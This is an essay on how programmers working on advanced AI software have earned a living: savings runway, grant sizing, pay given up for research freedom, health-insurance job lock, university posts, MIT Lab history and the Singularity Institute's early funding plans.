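# Earning a living and full-time work on advanced AI software: how programmers have been paid, and what has kept them away

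## What a year of full-time AI programming costs the programmer

Advanced AI software is code meant to build or study AI systems of broad ability, or to make them safe. Examples include a program for training a large language model and a tool for examining what such a model has learned. The term excludes routine applications, such as a chatbot for a shop's website. People have tried to write advanced AI software since the 1950s, but many skilled programmers who wanted to join them have spent most of their working hours on other things because nobody paid them to do this work. Typically, such a programmer has a salaried job, rent to pay, perhaps a family, and a project too large for evenings. To work on the project full time, the programmer must either find someone to pay for it or go without pay for a period.

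Some programmers have wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Around 2000, a few hoped to write a seed AI, which would improve its own code until it surpassed its makers. They expected it to bring about the singularity, their name for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the rapid change that would follow. Others work on AI safety, the research and engineering meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm.

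The money has come from several sources. Universities employ professors, students and research software engineers, who write software for research. Charities use donations to employ programmers. A small group can do contract work and spend the fees on its own research, a form of cross-subsidy. Investors buy part of a start-up and expect it to grow. Established companies pay salaries. Sponsors pay some maintainers of open-source software, which anyone may use and change. Maintainers keep a program working and decide which changes to accept. Foundations and other funders make grants to individuals so that they can leave their jobs. Fellowships pay a stipend, a fixed sum for living costs during a set period, usually without employment benefits. Private donors support some people directly, and a few of those donors took well-paid jobs in order to give away much of their salary, which advocates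 call earning to give.

Companies now pay for much of the work on advanced AI software. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to US Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers and found 68% of them in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001. In late 2026, a programmer whom a leading AI company wants to hire has no trouble earning a living from this work. People whose work no company buys do have trouble: independent researchers, many open-source maintainers, and some safety researchers.

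### Runway, spare hours and the size of a grant

A programmer who leaves a job to work unpaid has a runway, the number of months before the money runs out:

runway = savings ÷ (monthly spending − monthly income)

A programmer who has saved $90,000, spends $5,000 a month and has no income can work for 18 months before the money runs out. If the programmer sells one day a week to a client and earns $2,000 a month from it after tax, the monthly shortfall drops to $3,000 and the savings last 30 months. Four days in five remain for the project, so those 30 months provide the equivalent of 24 months of full-time work, six more than with no paid work.

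| Paid days a week | Monthly shortfall | Runway | Full-time effort on the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5,000 | 18 months | 18 months |
| 1 | $3,000 | 30 months | 24 months |
| 2 | $1,000 | 90 months | 54 months |

The gain depends on the day rate. A paid day adds to the total time for AI work whenever working five such days a week would bring in more than the programmer spends. Here, five days a week would bring in $10,000 a month against $5,000 of spending. At half the rate, there is no gain. One paid day a week then brings in $1,000 a month and stretches the runway to 22.5 months, but four-fifths of that is 18 months, the same as with no paid work. Paid work also delays the project. The 54 months of effort in the last row take seven and a half years to deliver, which is too long for a project that will be obsolete in two.

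Savings also take time to build. A programmer who takes home $8,000 a month and spends $5,000 needs 30 months of employment to save $90,000, which then covers 18 months of expenses. If the programmer spends only $4,000 a month, the same sum takes 22.5 months to save and lasts 22.5 months. Part of the time covered by savings also goes to looking for the next job. If the search takes three months, 18 months of savings leave 15 months for the work itself.

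Keeping the job and working on the software in spare time avoids all of this, but it is slow. Eight hours a week for 50 weeks is 400 hours a year, so it takes five years to match one full-time year of 2,000 hours. Some of each session also goes to rereading the code and recalling why the last experiment failed. If that takes half an hour, one eight-hour Saturday a week leaves seven and a half useful hours, and matching the full-time year takes five years and four months. Splitting the same eight hours into four evenings leaves six useful hours and raises the total to six years and eight months. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code with little supervision, make each hour more productive, but full-time rivals have them too.

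A grant can replace the salary, but programmers commonly make the mistake of asking only for their living costs. A programmer who spends $60,000 a year and, without an employer, needs another $12,000 for health insurance and a pension must have $72,000 after tax. If tax takes 25% of the grant, the grant must be $72,000 ÷ 0.75, or $96,000. (Adding 25% to $72,000 gives $90,000, which leaves the programmer $4,500 short after tax.) A grant of $60,000 would leave $45,000 after tax and $33,000 after insurance and pension, enough for less than seven months at $5,000 a month. Real tax systems are more complicated than a flat 25%, and some let the self-employed deduct premiums and pension contributions, which would reduce the grant needed somewhat.

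The $12,000 allowance is roughly fair for a single American. In its *Employer Health Benefits 2025 Annual Survey* (2025), the health-policy organisation KFF put the average premium for one employee at $9,325, counting the shares of both employer and worker. That would leave under $2,700 for a pension. According to KFF, people who bought their own insurance in 2024 paid premiums averaging $540 a month, or $6,480 a year, which would leave about twice as much. The allowance is far too small for a family. KFF's *Private Insurance* gives an average family premium of $28,303 for employer plans in 2026, of which the worker pays $7,471. A programmer who resigns loses the employer's share of $20,832. With family cover at that price, $60,000 of other spending and no pension, the programmer would need a grant of about $117,700.

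None of these sums includes forgone pay, which is what the programmer would have earned in the best available job. The programmer pays for rent and food either way, so those bills determine whether a year of independent work is affordable, but not how much the programmer gives up to do it. For example, two people might have identical bills, but one could earn $120,000 and the other $400,000. A $96,000 grant would keep both of them housed, but the first would give up $24,000 in salary before tax and the second $304,000. A funder who pays only enough to live on therefore depends on people willing to accept that loss, and economists have some evidence on how many there are.

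### Lower pay in exchange for freedom

Most of this evidence concerns scientists, and it usually measures their freedom to publish. Scott Stern's *Do scientists pay to be scientists?* (2004) started the discussion. Stern compared the job offers that each biologist had received, so differences in ability between biologists could not explain the result. Firms that restricted publishing offered higher wages. Scientists who chose the more open firms were in effect giving up pay to be able to publish.

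Comparing job offers gives an average market price, but not how much pay any one scientist would have given up. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest wage they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in their publishing rules. The answers varied widely, and some respondents seemed to regard publishing as a burden. Sauermann and Roach then surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for work. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) reports that some would not give up publishing at almost any price, while over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for nothing.

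In the 2014 survey, candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who trained at top institutions, said they would give up more pay to be able to publish. They still cost more to hire than other candidates, even where the employer allowed publishing, because their market salaries were higher to begin with and the discount didn't close the gap. The questions were also hypothetical, and the candidates had yet to turn down a real salary.

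Sauermann and Roach point out that a scientist who accepts less pay in order to build a reputation may later want more pay, or leave. The same could easily be true of a programmer who lives on a stipend for a year to build a public record and then joins a company. In that case the funder has paid for one year of work, and should not count on the programmer making a career of it.

Comparisons of actual earnings are harder to interpret, because the people who stay in universities differ from the people who leave. Balsmeier and Pellens (2016), in *How much does it cost to be a scientist?*, found that academic scientists earned 28% less than industrial ones, or 13% less after adjusting for self-selection and personal characteristics. Differences between the two groups of people therefore explained more than half of the gap. They also estimated that academics could have earned more in industry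 the more time they spent on development, and less the more time they spent on research. This suggests that people who build things, as programmers mostly do, give up more pay by staying in universities than people who study them.

In AI the gap has been much wider. Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left universities permanently for industry with similar researchers who moved between universities. Those who left for industry earned 63% more and published 65% fewer papers a year. In 2021 the best-paid 1% in industry earned $1.94 million, in 2015 dollars, compared with $392,000 for the best-paid 1% in universities. Twenty years earlier the figures were $595,000 and $301,000. I would not treat the whole 63% as pay given up for freedom, since companies also offer computing power and colleagues, and the people with the best offers are the most likely to leave.

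Staying outside industry cost a leading AI researcher about five times as much in lost pay in 2021 as in 2001, whatever share of the pay gap reflects the value researchers place on freedom.

In a survey experiment, *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) asked researchers how much they would pay for guaranteed funding and for relief from duties. Their answers again varied considerably, and those with higher hourly earnings would pay more for free time. This is consistent with people valuing their time by the pay they give up, though all the respondents already had research posts. There is less evidence of this kind on programmers without doctorates, who write much of the open-source software.

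### Why long hours can pay more than in proportion

The runway table assumes that a programmer can earn the same daily rate working one day a week as working five. In some professions that is badly wrong. *A Grand Gender Convergence* (Goldin, 2014) explains the pay gap between men and women by how pay varies with hours. Where colleagues cannot easily stand in for an employee, because clients want a particular person or because much of the useful information is shared in meetings, the employee's value to the firm falls faster than their hours. Where colleagues are good substitutes, an employee who works half the hours earns half the pay.

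In her model, a worker produces less per hour if their weekly hours fall below a threshold. In a hypothetical example, one job pays $100 an hour to people who work at least 45 hours a week and $60 an hour to everyone else, while another pays $75 an hour regardless of hours. At 50 hours a week, the first job pays $5,000 and the second pays $3,750. At 32 hours, the first pays $1,920 and the second pays $2,400. Someone in the first job who wants to cut their week from 50 hours to 32 would earn more by changing jobs, but would still lose 52% of their original pay for a 36% cut in hours.

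Economists summarise the relation as an elasticity, the percentage change in pay that goes with a 1% change in hours. When it is above one, pay rises faster than hours. Goldin found an elasticity of 1.34 among University of Michigan law graduates 15 years into their careers, or 1.16 after allowing for job tenure and past time off. At 1.34, working a fifth fewer hours goes with about 26% less pay.

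Programmers seem to be better off in this respect. Using US census survey data for 2009 to 2011, Goldin estimated the elasticity for about 95 high-paying occupations. It was above one for almost half of the business occupations, but for only one in science and technology, actuary. Technology and science jobs also scored lower on time pressure and contact with others, as her theory predicts. So the contractor's one day a week is a plausible assumption, with two reservations. The estimates cover people who worked at least 35 hours a week, so they are weak evidence about a job of one or two days. Goldin also notes that measurement errors in hours bias the estimates downward. More generally, though, *Nonlinear Occupations and Female Labor Supply Over Time* reports that both the share of people in jobs that reward long hours and the premium for those hours have grown over four decades.

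Leaving work altogether may cost more than shortening the week. Goldin cites earlier work with Lawrence Katz on Harvard graduates who finished college around 1990. Fifteen years later, an 18-month break, the same length as the runway in the first example, was associated with earnings 41% lower for holders of a business degree, 29% lower for those with a law degree or a doctorate, and 15% lower for doctors of medicine. If the 29% applied to a programmer, the pay lost after returning to work would match the salary forgone during the break in a little over five years. That figure probably overstates the danger, because people who take breaks differ from those who don't, and most of these graduates did not spend the time writing software that a later employer could inspect.

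### Health insurance and leaving a job

In the United States a job usually comes with health insurance, and KFF counts 154 million people under 65 on employer plans. Economists call the reluctance to leave a job for fear of losing that insurance "job lock". It is hard to measure because jobs with insurance tend to be better in other ways too, so people would stay in them anyway.

In *The Evolution of Job Lock in the U.S.*, Bailey, Colman and Dave (2022) dealt with this by first looking at workers with insurance from their own employer. They compared workers whose partners also had employer insurance, and who therefore risked little by changing jobs, with workers whose partners had none. They then made the same comparison among workers without insurance from their own job and subtracted the result, to remove any other effect of a partner's insurance on job changes. In a national survey that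 followed 83,000 people between 2001 and 2019, being the family's only source of cover was associated with 28% fewer job changes. When they instead compared workers with and without health conditions that insurers used to refuse, they found a reduction of 32% to 45%.

Bailey, Colman and Dave found no sign that the Affordable Care Act reduced job lock, even though from 2014 it barred insurers from refusing people with existing conditions. In one of their two datasets, the estimate of job lock rose from 28% to 44%. They suggest that the act's requirement to hold insurance may have made employer cover more desirable.

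Other results are less uniform. Gilleskie and Lutz (1999) noted in *The Impact of Employer-Provided Health Insurance on Dynamic Employment Transitions* that most earlier studies put the loss of mobility at 20% to 40%, though a few found none. A 1994 study, described in The Incidental Economist's *Job lock*, found that state laws letting people keep an employer's plan after leaving raised turnover by 10%. The study treated this as a lower bound because those who left had to pay the high premiums themselves. The effect may be absent among young adults. Bailey and Chorniy (2016) found in *Employer-Provided Health Insurance and Job Mobility* that young adults changed jobs no more often after the law let them stay on their parents' plans. Gruber and Madrian found the evidence for an effect on job mobility convincing but thought the resulting loss of welfare was probably modest.

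Nearly all these studies count moves from one employer to another. A programmer who leaves to live on savings or a grant is closer to the self-employed, and the act did affect self-employment for a time. Blume-Kohout (2024), in *Entrepreneurship Lock and the Demand for Health Insurance*, looked at adults aged 30 to 64 who had no other source of cover and a condition for which insurers could once refuse them. Their probability of being self-employed rose by 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points in 2015 and 2016, then fell back in 2017 and 2018 as doubts grew about whether the new insurance markets would last. Schaller and Zerpa (2026), in *Job Loss and Health Insurance Coverage*, estimate that losing a job cut insurance coverage by about 16 percentage points before 2014 and by about 10 afterwards.

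Insurance is mostly a budget item for a healthy 25-year-old programmer, but it can be the deciding factor for a 45-year-old with a chronic illness and a family on the plan. Even a one-year grant that includes the premiums may not be enough for the older programmer, whose worry is about the year after. The price of insurance in that second year has also become harder to predict. Enhanced tax credits had lowered premiums for many people who bought their own insurance, but the credits expired at the end of 2025, according to KFF.

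## University and laboratory posts for people who write AI software

Artificial intelligence took its name from a summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956. John McCarthy, then an assistant professor of mathematics there, applied to the Rockefeller Foundation for funding with Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories. The foundation had doubts but granted $7,500, mostly for the academics' summer salaries and expenses, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Companies paid their own researchers. The grant was a little over half of the $14,000 that the applicants had requested, according to Judith Hertog in Dartmouth's alumni magazine. It was worth roughly $90,000 in today's money, slightly less than the one-year grant for a single programmer calculated above.

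IBM's staff did not need Rockefeller money, but they depended on IBM's interest in AI, which declined. An internal report of about 1960 opposed broad support for the field. Military funding lasted longer. The US Air Force paid for almost all the work on the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program that many people regard as the first successful AI program. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote it with J.C. Shaw, a programmer at the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's think tank.

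### Programmers on the MIT payroll

In 1957 McCarthy and Minsky started an AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a verbal agreement with Jerome Wiesner, who ran a military-funded electronics laboratory there. McCarthy recalled that they got "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch". In return they helped supervise six graduate students whom the laboratory had agreed to support.

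From 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid for the same kind of arrangement on a much larger scale. According to the National Research Council, Project MAC, an MIT project to let many people share one computer, had $2.3 million a year and spent about a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives. ARPA funded the centre as a whole, and the professors decided whom to employ. A programmer could therefore spend months on an operating system without anyone writing a proposal for it.

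The arrangement was also open to people without doctorates. Richard Stallman joined the AI Laboratory in 1971 as a Harvard undergraduate and worked there as a systems programmer until 1984. In a talk on the GNU website, Stallman recalls that Russ Noftsker hired him. Noftsker later became the first head of Symbolics, the company Stallman blames for emptying the laboratory.

ARPA tightened its terms for AI funding after 1969. A new director gave AI its own budget line, which brought closer scrutiny, and Congress restricted the Pentagon to research with a direct military use. Funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon hardly fell, but the agency wanted interim reports and tangible results. Its speech-understanding programme, which began in 1971, cost $3 million a year for five years. One Carnegie Mellon system may have exceeded the original goals, but ARPA and the researchers disagreed about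 the tests, and the agency dropped the planned five-year follow-up. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on speech as students at Carnegie Mellon, took their doctorates in 1975 and went to IBM, one of the few places still working on the problem at that scale.

### Symbolics, Lisp Machines Inc. and Stallman

During the 1970s Richard Greenblatt and others at the MIT laboratory built the Lisp machine, a computer designed to run programs in McCarthy's language, Lisp. They wanted to sell it but disagreed about how to fund a company. Weinreb (2009), a founder of Symbolics, recalled that Greenblatt wanted no outside investment and meant to be chief executive. The others thought that a hardware manufacturer needed capital, and they doubted that Greenblatt could run one. They formed two companies, Greenblatt's Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) and the investor-backed Symbolics.

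Companies had begun to buy the programmers' time before that. By 1980 most of the laboratory's staff divided their time between MIT and commercial projects, according to the Stallman biography *Free as in Freedom*, which left them less time to maintain the laboratory's own software. Companies then began to hire them outright.

In a passage quoted in *Trouble in Paradise*, Stallman says the people who remained were professors, students and researchers who didn't know how to maintain the system and didn't want to know. Machines broke and nobody repaired them. Training new programmers seemed pointless because everyone expected Symbolics to hire them too.

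Weinreb rejected this account. He said that Symbolics hired four full-time employees and one part-time employee from the laboratory, and that the same people would have left even if there had been only one company. Eric Raymond's *The End of Elder Days* mentions the high-paying start-up jobs but dates the death blow to 1983, when the manufacturer of the laboratory's ageing computers cancelled their successor. The laboratory's operating system would not run on anything else. Stallman and Weinreb may disagree less than they seem to, because if only a handful of people could repair the system, five departures would have been enough to stop the repairs.

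Stallman stayed at MIT and spent much of the next two years giving LMI equivalents of Symbolics's improvements. He has always said he wrote them himself. According to Newquist's *The Brain Makers*, Symbolics officials claimed that he was forwarding their code, and their programmers watched his screen over the network to prove it. MIT told him to keep away from the Lisp projects but let him keep using the computers.

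In January 1984 Stallman resigned so that MIT could not claim ownership of his next project, the free operating system GNU. The laboratory's director let him keep using its facilities free of charge, including computers that few individuals could have bought. He sold tapes of his text editor, Emacs, for $150 each. In a 2001 speech he remembered getting eight to ten orders a month, or $1,200 to $1,500, and said he could have lived on that because he lived like a student. Later he also earned money by programming and teaching, and in 1990 he won a MacArthur fellowship.

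### What the posts pay now

Few university programmers today have a post like Stallman's. The best pay figures come from the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers departments that grant doctorates in the United States and Canada. The table gives US medians from its chapters on pay, *Faculty Salaries* and *Graduate Support*. Postdoctoral and faculty salaries are on a nine-month basis. The last two columns describe common practice, which varies between universities.

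| Post | Median pay, 2025 | Usual contract | What earns the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student (research assistant) | about $27,000 | five or six years, with funding renewed along the way | papers and a thesis |
| Postdoctoral researcher | $66,504 | one to three years | papers |
| Teaching professor or lecturer | $114,344 | renewable, often one to five years | teaching |
| Assistant professor | $131,032 | about six years, then tenure or departure | papers and grants |

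A doctoral student's freedom depends on who pays the stipend. Outside grants pay for about 60% of research assistants, so their code has to serve the grant. Universities pay for 99% of teaching assistants, who may be freer to choose a topic but have to spend part of the week teaching. Some universities pay well above the median stipend. UW–Madison (2025) set its minimum for research assistants on half-time appointments at $37,417 for 2026–27, and it waives tuition and provides health insurance. The programmer in the earlier examples, who spends $5,000 a month, could live on that minimum for only seven and a half months, and on the median stipend for less than five and a half.

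Postdocs can live on their pay, though not lavishly. FASEB's *Washington Update*, citing an official audit, reports median pay of $60,000 to $62,200 in 2023 for postdocs across all fields with US federal support. Short contracts harm software more than the level of pay does. A postdoc with a two-year contract spends much of the second year looking for the next job, and needs finished papers to get it. Postdocs have often left by the time other researchers come to depend on the software they wrote.

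A full-time lecturer earns a good living but has to fit any programming around teaching. Part-time lecturers are much worse off. The American Association of University Professors found that they earned an average of $4,093 for a standard course in 2024–25, so a part-time lecturer would need to teach 15 courses a year to gross $60,000.

The Taulbee survey has no category for research software engineers. British universities generally put them on the same pay scale as postdocs, at roughly £40,000 to £50,000 a year. Many of these engineers have contracts that end with a particular grant. Some universities instead employ a central group of engineers and charge research projects for their time, so an engineer can move to another project when a grant runs out. Promotion within these groups tends to mean managing other engineers, and outside them there is often no senior post to be promoted to.

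### Why papers count for more than code

Promotion committees can judge papers more easily than software. A paper has a date, a fixed text and a list of authors, and referees have approved it. A committee can count a candidate's papers and citations even if none of its members know the subject. Software can change every week, it may have 50 contributors, and its users may never cite it. Most maintenance also produces nothing new to publish. An engineer who spends a year keeping a program working on new hardware may save a hundred other people a month of work each, but gain no publications from it. Research funders also favor new results over maintenance.

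Universities produce important software when the program is itself a research result. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* cites Spark and Ray, which spread a computation over many machines. Researchers at Berkeley built both and could publish papers on the ideas in them. Members of the two teams then founded companies, Databricks and Anyscale, which pay people to maintain the code.

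Most academics depend on software. In 2014 Simon Hettrick and colleagues at Britain's Software Sustainability Institute surveyed 417 researchers at 15 leading British universities. They found that 92% used research software, 69% said their work would be impractical without it, and 56% wrote some of their own. A fifth of those who wrote software had no training in software development.

Hettrick's institute had helped to launch the job title of research software engineer two years earlier, partly to give universities a position they could advertise and promote people to. Britain's engineering research council later created fellowships for these engineers. In 2013 the US National Science Foundation began letting applicants list software among their research products. The *Journal of Open Source Software*, founded in 2016, publishes short papers about programs after referees have checked the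 code, tests and documentation.

The journal gives programmers a paper that a committee will recognise, but this rewards the first release of a program far more than long-term maintenance. The central groups seem the more useful reform for someone who needs a stable income, because they pay a salary whether or not the work leads to a publication.

### How many AI researchers leave for companies

In the payroll study by Akcigit and colleagues, the share of academic AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. After 2017, young researchers' moves to large, old firms increased, while their moves to other firms stayed level. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

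Payroll records let the study follow people after they stopped publishing, which studies based only on papers cannot do. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki and colleagues, 2025) relied on publication data and found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave. The payroll data end in 2021, before the boom that followed ChatGPT. They also include people only after they publish a first paper, so a programmer who maintained a laboratory's software for ten years without co-authoring a paper would not appear.

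More recently, however, industry's share of new AI PhDs has fallen. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts it at 77% in 2022 and 65% in 2024, among those in the United States and Canada who took jobs in industry, universities or government. The number who went to companies still rose, from 280 to 288, but the number who went to universities rose more, from 79 to 145. In computing as a whole, the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* puts industry's share of new US doctorates with known jobs at 60.4% in 2020 and 61.4% in 2025.

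Companies have kept hiring about as many new AI PhDs as before, and universities have hired more. The index does not show how many of the 145 got permanent posts. Many were probably postdocs, since the Computing Research Association found 6.6% fewer assistant professors in 2025 in the departments it tracks over time, although departments expected to hire more.

Some researchers have worked for a university and a company at the same time. Akcigit and colleagues found that more academic AI researchers held second jobs after 2017 than before, and their data miss most consulting income. Professors interviewed for Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) disagreed about whether joint appointments had since become rarer.

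Companies attract programmers with larger research budgets as well as higher pay. A programmer who wants to train very large models can't do it on a university's budget. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the US government spent $1.5 billion on non-defence academic AI research in 2021, and that Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone.

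### Pei Wang and the case for staying

Pei Wang has designed an AGI system while earning a living as a university teacher. Wang began work on NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, in China in the 1980s and completed a doctorate on it at Indiana University in 1995. After a few years at an AI start-up, Wang moved to Temple University in Philadelphia in the early 2000s and has taught computer science there since.

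NARS is meant to reason when it has too little knowledge and too little time, which Wang regards as the normal condition of any intelligent system. It attaches two numbers to each belief. Frequency is the share of the evidence that supports the belief, and confidence rises with the amount of evidence:

frequency = supporting evidence ÷ total evidence

confidence = total evidence ÷ (total evidence + 1)

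NARS rests entirely on a logic that Wang developed over decades and that few other researchers use. In this logic, after one white swan, "swans are white" has a frequency of 1 but a confidence of only 0.5. After ten swans, nine of them white, the frequency is 0.9 and the confidence about 0.91. Companies were unlikely to pay for the development of such a system, but Wang didn't need a large grant because NARS runs on an ordinary computer.

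Teaching paid Wang's living costs but took up much of the working year. A lecturer who kept the three summer months free for research, and one day a week during the other nine, would have 4.8 months of research a year, or eight full-time years over two decades. That is twice what a programmer with eight spare hours a week would manage, and the income is secure for as long as the university renews the contract. Progress on a large program would still be slow at that rate. Patrick Hammer, who took a doctorate under Wang at Temple, wrote much of the later open-source code for Wang's program. Other AGI designers found university money for their programmers, as the OpenCog project did in Hong Kong.

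The usual reply to complaints about academic pay is that universities offer a freedom that companies do not, and Wang's career supports it. Geoffrey Hinton, a more famous example, worked on neural networks as a professor in Toronto through years when most AI researchers had little interest in them, and joined Google only in 2013, after they had begun to succeed. Companies give their researchers less room for such unpopular work. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites several studies finding that AI research, especially work involving companies, has narrowed to fewer tasks and methods. The essay *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* argues that universities should not try to compete on pay at all.

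Tenure protects that freedom, but the share of US faculty in full-time tenured or tenure-track posts fell from 53.1% in 1987 to 31.8% in 2023, according to the AAUP. The teachers' union NEA (2026) describes hiring freezes and cuts to tenure-track posts at many institutions. Programmers have benefited least from tenure because it goes to people who publish. The MIT programmers of the 1970s had great freedom without tenure, but only while the professors could find money for them. A programmer can still spend ten years on one AI system at a university, but usually has to qualify as a professor or lecturer first and then write the software in the time left over.

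## How the Singularity Institute planned and paid for full-time work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American programmer who wanted to write a seed AI, could not take the university route because he had no degree. In a mailing-list exchange in late 1998, he guessed that a greater-than-human AI would cost about $1 billion at the low end, based on how many programmers it would need and for how long. A year later, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described how to begin with far less money.

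He aimed to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that nanotechnology would soon produce weapons able to destroy humanity. The core of the AI would be an open-source program called Aicore. Companies would build products on it, and their improvements would be added to Aicore until it could support a seed AI. A new programming language, Flare, would make the later stages easier to write. A charity, the Singularity Institute, would employ the central developers.

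### What each sum would buy

Yudkowsky knew of at least three people who might help part-time, so work could start with no money, though it was "going to be pretty slow". Without funding, he too would soon have to work on the project very part-time.

| Money available | What Yudkowsky expected it to pay for |
|---|---|
| nothing | about three part-time volunteers |
| about $30,000 | a full-time start, with a return to part-time work if no more money came |
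| about $100,000 | a start with two full-time developers, one on Flare and Yudkowsky on Aicore |
| $300,000 | the same two developers for at least three years |
| about $10 million | teams of developers, professional writers and a central office |
| $100 million to $1 billion or more | the seed AI itself and the research to support it |

He warned that even the order of magnitude was a guess, because charities published so little about their costs. The $300,000 would pay two developers $50,000 a year each for three years, with nothing left for computers, lawyers or an office.

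Yudkowsky wanted the two programmers to produce an early success that would bring in larger donors, because he did not think two people could finish the job. Most of the first money would therefore go to Flare, which was conventional enough to hand to another programmer. He hoped to release a first version of Flare within six months to a year of starting, while Aicore would need two or three years before it did anything impressive.

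### The case for paying people

Large open-source projects had managed without any full-time developers, and Linux had begun in a Finnish student's spare time. Yudkowsky thought Aicore and Flare needed full-time developers because they were new ideas, not improvements on existing tools. A project that one person runs in their spare time can stop whenever that person's life changes. He also expected developers working in one place to be faster than volunteers working over the internet.

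He also objected to the idea that altruists should not expect pay. He thought trying to build a seed AI was as real a job as running a factory, and that a rich economy could afford to employ people on it. Anyone who gave the project most of their time should receive a salary if the institute could afford one. People who gave a few hours, or who already had enough money, could remain volunteers. He wrote that asking the others for hard sacrifices "burns" willpower to replace funding, and that he would do it only as a last resort.

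Yudkowsky judged a plan by how much of people's maximum effort it needed on an ordinary day. In his view, a plan that needs 50% is solid, one that needs 90% is a shoestring operation, and one that needs 100% will not work. A plan that needs 90% leaves almost nothing in reserve when something goes wrong, and people burn out, "especially programmers". He was more impressed by someone who planned well enough to make 16-hour days unnecessary.

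He acknowledged that an adequate donor might be so hard to find that a plan depending on one was more fragile than a plan depending on sacrifice. But he thought a project with very little money would probably never produce a seed AI, so the project should aim for proper funding and start with less if it had to.

Yudkowsky ruled out investors in advance, though they were an obvious source of money in 1999, at the height of the internet boom. He thought building a company would take too long, and he put the chance of failure at 90%. An investor would probably insist on keeping the code private. Ten paid developers would then do all the work, whereas an open project might have one paid developer and a thousand volunteers. He thought giving up the volunteers for more paid staff was "probably a net loss". He also doubted that any investor would accept profit as a mere side effect.

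That comparison depends heavily on there being a thousand volunteers. If each gave two hours a week, they would supply 2,000 hours, as much as 50 people working 40 hours. A hundred volunteers would supply only as much as five such people, less than the investor's ten developers.

Without investors, the project would have to rely on foundations and wealthy individuals. Foundations usually tie a grant to a particular project, so Yudkowsky preferred individuals, who could fund whatever mattered most. He expected little from small donors, since even charities that seek small gifts typically get 80% of their money from a few large gifts. As a last resort, he would build an AI that taught children mathematics, because more foundations could fund that.

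### What changed after July 2000

Yudkowsky founded the institute on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The Atkinses were also its first main donors. The institute gained tax-exempt status in April 2001. In a notice on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology charity, Yudkowsky invited donations and said the long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach the seed AI.

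By then he had marked much of his plan as obsolete. He now thought a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had believed, so a private research team could write it in three stages. The institute no longer planned to develop it as open-source software, and the AI industry might be unnecessary. The sections on how to set up an institute had also served their purpose. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than expected.

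In a mailing-list reply in July 2001, Yudkowsky said that outsiders could contribute little because writing a mind would take continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team. He said a part-time volunteer might still write a clearly defined piece, but as a member of a closed project.

This change removed much of his case against investors. The project no longer had a thousand volunteers to lose, and investors often fund small private teams that keep their code secret. His remaining objections concerned the purpose of the work and the time a company would take. Salaries also became more important, because people who must understand the whole design can't easily contribute in their spare evenings.

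### Flare

Flare remained open source. On the project's website, the Singularity Institute (2001) described it as the first "annotative" programming language. Programs and data would both be written in XML, a text format that lets programmers add information to any element without breaking the rest. An AI written in Flare could more easily examine and change its own code. The institute hoped to write the first line of code in late August 2001. If Flare was not ready when work on the AI began, the programmers would use Python.

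Yudkowsky announced the launch that July and attached a statement by the project's leader, Dmitriy Myshkin. Myshkin looked forward to working with "programmers and volunteers" and did not mention pay. The Flare Project website listed a team of five, including Myshkin and Yudkowsky.

Flare was supposed to be an easy early success that would attract larger donors, but the institute cancelled it in 2003. Its staff later told Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, that the language could have taken off but that Yudkowsky had decided it was the wrong problem to solve. They did not blame a lack of money.

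### From programming to theory

According to Timelines, Yudkowsky told a mailing list in April 2003 that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book about rational thinking. The book probably grew into the long series of online essays he finished in 2009.

Meanwhile, the institute found larger donors. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. Ten months later Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal, began a fundraiser by offering to match up to $100,000 in donations. *SIAI—An Examination* (Reinhart, 2011) reviewed the institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2009. Yudkowsky received research grants from the institute until 2005 and a salary from 2006. In 2007 three donors gave a total of $323,000: Thiel $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000.

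The institute ran a conference, the Singularity Summit, and sponsored OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, but it did not spend this money on a team to write the seed AI. In 2009 it reported the theft of $118,803, more than Yudkowsky had estimated it would cost to start work with two developers.

The institute's research moved away from code. By 2011 one of its main questions was how a program could keep rewriting itself while holding to the same overall goal. Yudkowsky had come to think that writing the code was easy compared with knowing which code to write. He said he did not need to spend five years programming to learn that he could not yet write a safe AGI.

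### Salaries and room and board in 2011

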